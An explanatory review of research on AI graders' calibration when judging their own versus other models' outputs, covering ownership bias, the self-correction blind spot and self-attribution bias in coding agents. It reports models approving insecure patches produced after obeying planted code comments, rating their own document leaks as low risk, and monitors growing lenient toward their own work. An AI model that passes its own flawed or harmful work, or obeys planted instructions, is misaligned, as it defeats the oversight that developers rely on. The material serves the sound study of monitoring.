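# How well calibrated AI graders are on their own outputs and on those of other models

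## What a calibrated grader is, and what counts as its own work

An AI grader is a language model that assesses the output of a language model, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, a piece of code or the record of an agent's session. Researchers also call it a judge, verifier, evaluator or monitor. A grader is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are correct. For example, when it gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are. Developers use these grades to decide which outputs to reward in training, which models to release and which actions to flag for human review. Very often the grader is the same model that produced the output, or a closely related one, so it matters whether its confidence is more or less accurate on its own answers.

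A grade can serve as the reward in training, in which case the next model learns the grader's mistakes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside ranking models for deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company relies on its own models as graders. Claude Opus 4.8 screened episodes from the new model's training for cheating. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series, scored about 4,100 simulated sessions in the audit before release and reviewed the draft of the alignment assessment. Coding agents also review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base), and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of this practice.

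Self-grading also matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human attention during training. Several of the proposed methods use a model as the grader. When people cannot judge the work themselves, the grader's confidence may be their only signal of when to trust the grade.

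### Calibration and discrimination

Write $p_i$ for the confidence that a grader gives to answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that for every level of confidence $c$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of grades, not of a single grade. It also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

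The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts $N$ grades into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

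$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute level of the scores. Suppose a developer accepts every answer whose confidence reaches a threshold $t$. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that get through, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get through:

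$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = \Pr(p \ge t \mid y = 1), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = \Pr(p \ge t \mid y = 0).$$

Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them where they are. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, measures discrimination in a single number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and the AUROC is how often the bet wins. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With ties counted as half a win, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), the formula is

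$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence in a random correct answer and $p^{-}$ the confidence in a random wrong one.

A small example shows how far these measures can come apart. Of 100 answers, 60 are correct, and three graders assess all of them.

| Grader | Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
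| B | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% for each correct answer, 75% for each wrong one | 0.33 | 0.2265 | 1.0 |

Grader A is overconfident by 30 points throughout. Grader B has no calibration error, but it is no better than chance at picking out good answers. Grader C has the worst ECE of the three (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33) because it assigns 75% confidence to answers that are always wrong. With a threshold of 80%, though, C accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A grader's calibration therefore doesn't show how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

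C's fault is also easier to repair. A developer with a modest sample of checked answers would soon learn that 95% from this grader means "right" and 75% means "wrong", and could relabel the scores. Relabelling can't help B, because its scores are all the same. But a developer who trusts C's original scores and accepts everything above 50% will accept wrong answers. Ranking is enough for choosing the best of several candidate answers, but deciding which answers can skip human review requires either calibrated scores or a threshold that someone has tested.

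*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) notes that the Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. In the example, each grader's score is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4, which reflects only the mix of correct and wrong answers), plus the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, minus the variance in accuracy between the grader's confidence levels. This gives 0.24 + 0.09 − 0 for A, 0.24 + 0 − 0 for B, and 0.24 + 0.2265 − 0.24 for C. C has the best score because its discrimination (0.24) slightly outweighs its miscalibration (0.2265). The first term changes with the difficulty of the questions even when the grader stays the same.

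One weakness of ECE, which Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, C's two groups of scores fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.33. With two bins, split at 50%, both groups fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 87% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE drops to 0.27. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

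### Getting a confidence out of a grader

A grader's confidence depends on how the researcher obtains it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three common methods. The first, P(True), comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. The researcher shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability that the model replies with the word "true". This requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The second method doesn't, because the researcher asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage from 0% to 100%. The third uses a verbal scale. The model picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and the researcher converts the phrases into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

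Measured calibration depends heavily on how the model is asked for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked for its confidence in every answer option. The ECE was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with stated percentages and 0.45 with the verbal scale. Chat training itself tends to worsen calibration. Part of the verbal scale's error may also come from the conversion, which treats "very high" as complete certainty, though few people would mean that by it. Comparing a model's calibration on its own answers and on other models' answers is only informative if both are measured with the same method.

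Some studies measure confidence that an answer is correct, while others measure confidence that the grader's verdict is correct. A grader that is 95% sure an answer is wrong has high confidence in its verdict but low confidence in the answer. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measure confidence in verdicts. They gave 14 models pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is correct and the other subtly wrong, and asked each model to choose one and state its confidence. GPT-4o had an accuracy of about 50% and an ECE of 39 points. The best of the 14, Qwen3-235B, had an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 12 points. This kind of overconfidence was common across the models, and it can arise without any bias toward a model's own work.

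Many experiments on self-grading don't collect probabilities. Some record only whether the grader accepts or rejects each answer. If researchers know which answers are correct, they can compute true and false positive rates, which show whether the grader is lenient, meaning that it tends to accept wrong or risky work. For example, a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones is lenient. But researchers can't measure calibration from these decisions, because they don't include a probability to compare with how often the grader is right.

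Ratings from 0 to 10 give more detail, but a 7 doesn't mean that the answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Such ratings can still show discrimination, because the AUROC depends only on their order. Khullar and colleagues use them this way, checking ratings of code against whether the code passes its tests. Ratings also show shifts in leniency. Anthropic had Claude models score transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling the grader in one condition that an instance of Claude had produced the transcript and in the other that another company's model had. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the transcript came from Claude. The test measures this small favouritism, but it doesn't measure how often the grader is right when it is 90% sure.

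### Three meanings of "own"

The word "own" covers at least three relations between a grader and an answer, and they can occur separately.

A text is most plainly a grader's own work when the grader generated it. Researchers call such text on-policy and text from elsewhere off-policy. A language model carries no memory from one conversation to the next, so a grader shown its own answer in a new conversation has only the text to go on. Authorship could still affect the grade, because the misconception that caused an error may also keep the grader from noticing it, or because the model assigns higher probability to its own phrasing than to that of others.

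Whether a grader appears to have written a text depends on how the text is presented. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some assigned to the user and some to the assistant, which is the model itself. A researcher can put text by a person or another model into an assistant turn, so that the grader appears to have written it, or put the grader's own answer into a user turn, so that it appears to come from someone else. Khullar and colleagues distinguish this implicit attribution from an explicit label such as "you wrote this". The two cues may have different effects, so an experiment that uses only one doesn't show what the other would do.

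The model being graded may also be related to the grader. It may be an earlier version, a smaller model from the same series, or a model trained on much the same data. Claude Mythos 5 grading Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of same-family grading, and a Claude model grading a GPT model is an example of cross-family grading. Product names don't reliably show how closely two models are related. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so one grading the other would be self-grading.

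### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing a model's calibration when it grades its own answers and when it grades another model's does not isolate the effect of authorship, because the two sets of answers can also differ in accuracy. Suppose a grader with no favouritism gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. If its own answers are right 90% of the time and a weaker model's are right 60% of the time, the grader will appear perfectly calibrated on its own work and overconfident by 30 points on the other model's. If the other model is stronger and the accuracies are reversed, the same grader will appear overconfident about its own work.

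Radharapu and colleagues found that a Llama 8B judge's stated confidence in its verdicts had an ECE of 0.188 on JudgeBench and 0.038 on RewardBench. They attribute the lower error on RewardBench to its easier material, on which judges are right so often that their habitually high confidence matches their accuracy.

Accept and reject verdicts have the same problem if they are judged only by the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of who wrote them. If 60 answers in 100 are correct, it accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. If only 20 in 100 are correct, it accepts 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so the share is 43%. The problem also affects preferences between answers since, as Khullar and colleagues point out, a strong model may favour its own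 output simply because that output is better.

Looking at correct and wrong answers separately removes the effect of the overall success rate, but it doesn't make all wrong answers equally easy to catch. A strong model's errors tend to be on hard problems, where any grader struggles. Self-grading also has its own selection effect. A model tends not to write an answer that it would recognise as wrong, so its errors are disproportionately ones it cannot detect. A grader may therefore pass more of its own errors than of another model's without rating anything higher for being its own. For a developer who relies on self-review, the result is just as bad as if the grader did favour its own work, but the remedy would be a grader that misses different errors, whereas changing the prompt might reduce a bias that comes from presentation.

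The cleanest way to isolate the effect of presentation is to place identical text in an assistant turn and in a user turn, so that quality, difficulty and style stay the same. Researchers can't tell from this comparison whether actual authorship also matters. To test that, they have to vary the source of the text independently of the turn in which it appears.

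## The same answer presented as the model's own and as a user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure confidence. They showed six open-weight chat models a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Most of the questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

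### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Chat models tend to be less well calibrated than base models, which have only learned to predict the next piece of text. This could be due to instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, or to the chat template, the format that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared base models, tuned models without the template, and tuned models with it. On MMLU, averaged over the three methods of asking for confidence, instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the template, with the answer in the assistant's turn, raised it by another 0.041.

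Most of the miscalibration therefore comes from the training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) links it to the training objective. Next-word prediction rewards a model for giving probabilities that match how often things occur, but preference training does not. The paper compares three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate good replies, and one also trained to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. The preference-trained version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Citing a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who chase high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

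### Ownership bias

The researchers then kept the template but put the answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The two prompts that asked for a percentage were roughly as follows:

| | Answer shown as the model's own | Answer shown in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message from the user | Asks the model to answer a question and lists four options | Presents a question "with answer": the question, the four options and one chosen letter |
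| Reply in the assistant's turn | One letter, which the researchers filled in | None |
| Request for confidence | A new message asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct | The same opening message asks how confident the model is that "the answer" is correct |

With all three methods of asking, average ECE and average confidence were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. ECE was higher by 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with percentages and 0.261 with the verbal scale, and confidence by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 respectively. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Since "your answer" is an explicit label, the experiment changes wording and placement together and can't show how much each contributes.

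The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.025 for the larger Llama to 0.436 for the larger Qwen with the verbal scale. With P(True), the smaller Qwen was 16 points more confident in answers shown as its own, yet its ECE rose by only 0.002. Its ECE would have risen more if it had already been overconfident about all the answers in the user's message, so it must have been underconfident about some of them.

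The researchers repeated the test without listed options, showing a single answer to each question. ECE was again higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Depending on the method of asking, the average increase was 0.080 to 0.142 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 0.063 to 0.080 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 0.063 to 0.181 on an open-ended version of MMLU. But the larger Qwen and Gemma models showed almost no difference on GSM8K. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, had increases of 0.077 to 0.113 on MMLU.

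This result is compatible with earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, though that work might suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a user who suggested a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 27%. But the user in that test expresses a belief, while the user in the ownership test asks about an answer without endorsing it. A model could defer too much to a user's opinions and still be stricter with answers in the user's message than with its own.

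### Does the remedy help a grader tell right from wrong?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting a model's answer in the user's message when asking the model for its confidence in that answer. This remedy requires no retraining. The table gives average ECE on MMLU for each version of the six models.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
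| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat template, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat template, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

With the verbal scale, the remedy gives a lower error than the base models have. With P(True), it removes about half of the gap.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had the model grade all four options in turn. Three quarters of the answers are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence on every option tends to improve the ECE. Suppose a grader gives every option a 75% chance of being correct. Its ECE is 0.50 and its Brier score 0.44. If a new prompt lowers that chance to 50% for every option, both scores fall to 0.25, but the grader still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

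The reported averages fit this explanation. For a grader that is overconfident at every level, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls by as much as average confidence does, whichever answers lose the confidence. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered average confidence by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179 with percentages, and by 0.268 and 0.261 with the verbal scale. The Brier scores are also consistent with it. A grader that gave 25% to every option would score 0.1875 without looking at the question. With the answer in the user's message, the models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with the verbal scale, so only the verbal scale did better than that constant guess, and only slightly.

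None of these measures isolates discrimination, but the paper's closing analysis gives some indication of it. The researchers plotted each answer's confidence in the two positions and marked which answers were correct. They found no clear separation between correct and wrong answers and concluded that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. A model's confidences in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% for answers shown as the model's own and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. The remedy did help with one group of wrong answers, which received up to 60% confidence in the assistant's turn and close to 0% in the user's message. If correct answers lost less confidence than these did, discrimination improved as well. An AUROC for each position would show whether it did.

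Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, recommend reporting AUROC beside ECE because ECE depends on how accurate the answers are. They also tested how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters an answer to a factual question, always in the assistant's turn, and had each model write only the probability that the answer was correct. The correct answer received just 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of pairs it received less, and in 46% the two tied. So when an answer appears as the model's own, the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

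Their experiment also found that when a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. Placement can't explain this preference, because every answer appeared in the same position, and the prompt didn't say who wrote any of them. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may simply be agreeing with its own belief. Moving the answer to the user's message wouldn't change that belief.

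### Answers that the model really chose

Another problem with the ownership experiment is that the models did not choose most of the answers presented as their own. On each MMLU question, the model would not have picked at least three of the four letters attributed to it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. That inference has some merit in ordinary use, where the model did choose the answer, perhaps through reasoning that is no longer visible. The experiment assigns answers regardless of what the model would choose, so the extra confidence is bound to be unwarranted.

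In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using answers that the model did choose. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and included either advice from a fictitious second model or no advice. They measured confidence using the model's internal probabilities, after rescaling them to match its accuracy.

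Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 and cut the rate at which it changed its mind from 32.5% to 13.1%. The answer contained no new information, so the whole increase was overconfidence. With no advice and the answer hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly right (an average error of 0.001), but with the answer visible it was 0.21 too high. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, showing it no longer reduced changes of mind, which occurred 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. The bias therefore depended on whose answer it appeared to be.

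Presenting an answer as the model's own makes the model more confident in it, but the model can still reject an obvious error. On a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its genuine, correct answers 8.8% of the time. The questions in these experiments were all short and had a fixed answer. Khullar and colleagues, in their work on self-attribution bias, look for a similar effect in code and actions that the grader has just generated.

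### The self-correction blind spot

A related experiment looks at what a model does about an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the correct answer. The errors came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake; and 448 harder solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

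$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

A blind spot of 0% means that where the error appears makes no difference, and 100% means that the model recovers only from errors in the user's message. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On the school mathematics problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18% of the time when it was in their own text. The models could evidently solve most of these problems, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

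The two conditions differ in more than apparent ownership. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the error is in its own text, it is already partway through a reply and may just end it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from ownership and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the error was still in the model's own text. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

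Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of self-correction examples in the models' training data. In common instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contains none of the words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets, nearly all of them outside mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy after an error in the model's own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The gap narrowed mostly because self-correction improved. Reasoning models, which are trained on such material, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% average doesn't apply to them.

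Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and, unlike Tsui, always told the model to check that reasoning for mistakes. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory file. They counted a success only if the model explicitly named the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label raised the success rate significantly, by 23 to 93 points. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain didn't come simply from pointing to the error.

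Chen and colleagues conclude that the external label matters more than "Wait", because a user's message worked about as well without that word as with it. But they put "Wait" in the user's message, where the claim already looks external, while Tsui put it in the model's own text. Their result therefore doesn't explain why "Wait" works in the model's own text. They used only 30 tasks per setting and chose ones where the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted, so the gains don't show how common the problem is. Final answers also changed little, since the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, though leaving it out is still a failure for someone who relies on the model to report errors.

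Both experiments mostly use errors that someone else wrote into the model's text. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. The models could have caught the errors they corrected here, but had missed them in their own work. They still didn't correct the rest, about nine in ten, and may not have known the right answers.

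## Agents rating code and actions they have just produced

A coding agent that reviews its own pull request is judging work that it actually wrote and that is longer than the work in the self-correction experiments. Khullar and colleagues tested this case, as well as agents rating the risk of an action they had just taken. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. Ownership bias, models' extra confidence in multiple-choice answers shown as their own, is a similar effect on much shorter text.

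### Apparent and real authorship

The researchers varied the actual source of each patch (a proposed change to code) or action and where it appeared in the conversation.

| Where the work appears | The grader generated it (on-policy) | Another model or a person generated it (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | The model writes a patch and rates it in one reply | The researchers put someone else's patch into the model's reply, and the model adds a rating |
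| Previous turn | The model's patch stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating | Someone else's patch stands in that earlier turn |
| Fresh context | A new conversation shows the patch in the user's message | A new conversation shows someone else's patch in the user's message |

The bias is the difference between the rating a model gives work in one of the assistant's turns and the baseline rating it gives the same work in a fresh context.

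### The tasks and the models

The main coding task used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. A model received an issue and the relevant files, wrote a patch in one attempt and rated how correct it was. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches worked.

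For a second coding task, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to introduce security flaws. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it. The other main tasks were about actions. One used 200 written computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scams, and the grader had not produced the action in any of them. Another used a simulation from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, in which a model handling company email could leak confidential documents to outsiders.

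The paper reports ten models but lists eleven, all released in 2024 or 2025 by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They include Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, as well as smaller and open-weight models. Each task involves only one patch or a few actions, so the results don't show how strong the bias would be after an agent had worked on something for hours.

### Higher ratings for wrong patches

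On code correctness, the AUROC (the chance that a correct patch is rated higher than a wrong one) was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn.

The AUROC fell because the ratings rose mostly for patches that failed their tests. A developer could have corrected for a uniform rise by raising the threshold for acceptance, but when the ratings of wrong patches move closer to those of correct ones, a new threshold can't fully restore the separation between them. The scale may account for part of the difference, since a correct patch already rated 9 out of 10 has little room to rise.

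These ratings can't show whether the graders were calibrated. Under the rubric, a 7 or 8 means that a patch is largely correct and passes most tests, but the researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed even one. A grader could therefore follow the rubric correctly and still give a failing patch a 7. The difference between the average ratings of failing and passing patches, which the paper calls "calibration", measures discrimination.

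With the insecure patches, the bias affected the decision to approve as well as the score. In one setting, a grader was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions when the patch appeared to be its own. This is clear evidence of leniency, but weaker evidence of how well the grader discriminates between sound and flawed patches, because every patch in the set had a security flaw and nobody measured how approval of sound patches would have changed.

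Some individual ratings moved from one end of the scale to the other. In the email simulation, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Across the tasks with such reversals, shifts towards leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as shifts towards strictness. In the computer-use scenarios, the researchers excluded cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or chose a safer one instead, so the shifts there describe only cases in which the model went along with the premise.

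It isn't clear which position in the conversation causes the most bias. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), used 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios and a risk scale from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 82 to 61 when the action was in a previous turn, and by 15.6 points when it was in the same turn. The 2026 paper concludes that the same turn has the strongest effect, and the AUROCs support this, but approvals of insecure patches in that paper rose most when the patch was in a previous turn.

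### Labels and longer reasoning

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the stated author, naming the grader itself, another model or nobody. Each grader's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. This is consistent with Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, in which a similar label shifted ratings by about 0.1 points. Moving a patch into the assistant's turn shifted ratings much more. If the same is true of multiple-choice answers, placement probably accounted for most of the ownership bias there too, although the words "your answer" changed along with the placement.

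The researchers tried these labels only in the fresh context, so their results don't show whether a developer could cancel the bias by leaving a patch in the assistant's turn and telling the model that someone else wrote it.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias on the insecure patches either. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the conversation as a whole may then look less like the model's own work.

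### What the figure of 0.99 refers to

Khullar and colleagues describe the fall from 0.99 in two ways, once as a change from a fresh context to the assistant's turn and once as a change from off-policy to on-policy grading. The paper reports 0.99 for three conditions:

| Where the patch appears | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | Not given |
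| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5's fall from 0.99 to 0.89 when rating its own patches measures self-attribution bias, because the grader stays the same and only the presentation changes. Comparing GPT-5's 0.89 with Claude Sonnet 4's 0.99 is less informative, because the grader changes along with the authorship. Claude Sonnet 4 might be less affected by this prompt format.

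The identity of the graders is slightly uncertain. The table follows the paper's chart caption, but according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the grader for the on-policy figures as well. According to the methods section, the paper doesn't present same-turn results for off-policy work, but the results include one.

The claim that real authorship matters has support beyond this one pair. Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches as well as their own. The gap between ratings given in a fresh context and ratings given when the patch appeared in the assistant's turn was usually largest when a model rated its own patch. Shared misconceptions can't explain this pattern, because a grader that shared the misconception behind an error would miss the error in a fresh context too. General leniency caused by the prompt format can't explain it either, because ratings of other models'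 patches would rise as much. The researchers infer that models recognise their own text in some way, but they don't know how.

### Why tests on other models' work are misleading

This pattern complicates testing a self-grader. A developer can reuse a fixed set of labelled outputs for every new grader, but most of those outputs will come from other models or from people. The grader may then do well on the set even with the prompt format that makes it lenient towards its own work.

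Suppose a developer tests a self-review prompt on another model's patches and finds that rejecting every patch rated below 8 stops 95% of the wrong ones. In use, the grader gets the same prompt right after writing its own patches. If it now rates wrong patches two points higher, those that would have received a 6 or 7 pass the threshold. The developer won't notice unless someone checks the accepted patches independently. A more reliable test would have the model write new patches, ask for ratings at exactly the same point as in use, and compare them with test results or human judgments.

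Off-policy tests can sometimes reveal the bias. The 21-point fall in risk ratings came from computer-use scenarios in which the grader had generated none of the actions. The effect was less consistent across models when they rated essays written by others. By the paper's ranking, three of ten models were more lenient on average when an essay appeared to be their own, and seven were stricter. A good result on an off-policy test is therefore weak evidence that a model grades its own outputs reliably.

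### Own work in a fresh context

The experiments so far compare positions in the conversation. They leave open whether a model is lenient towards its own work when nothing in the conversation suggests that the work is its own. Gabriel Wu, a co-author of a paper on confessions (reports that a model gives on its own conduct in a follow-up turn), raised this question in an online discussion with Khullar and colleagues. Wu pointed out that models also differ in the quality of their work and proposed a control. Write $S(A,B)$ for the average score that grader $A$ gives to work by $B$. The leniency of two models towards their own work is then

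$$\frac{S(A,A)+S(B,B)}{2}-\frac{S(A,B)+S(B,A)}{2}.$$

Each model appears once as grader and once as author on each side of the subtraction, so overall differences in grading generosity and author quality cancel out.

Khullar replied with a chart of code ratings for each pair of models. Models showed little systematic leniency towards their own code when it appeared in a fresh context. Wu was surprised that they were more lenient with their own code than with others' when it appeared in a previous turn. Wu also noticed that almost all the graders scored GPT-5's code no higher than code by the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the problems were too easy or the ratings uninformative. That observation is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, and it's a reason not to expect such good discrimination from other graders or on other tasks.

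A small experiment in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models show little leniency toward their own work in a fresh context. GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro estimated the chance that a finished patch was correct. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Kaddour and colleagues call this self-preference, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Wu's formula gives 73% for a model's own patches and 71% for the other model's. Both graders may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better, since GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment. With a sample of 25, the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias.

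### Moving the review to a new context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the work, with whatever transcript the grader needs, into a new context for review. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to process the material again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse stored calculations from the agent's session. Anthropic gives similar advice in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, where a reviewing subagent can see the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes.

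Direct evidence on how much a fresh session helps with realistic reviews is weak. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, documents and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the model found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

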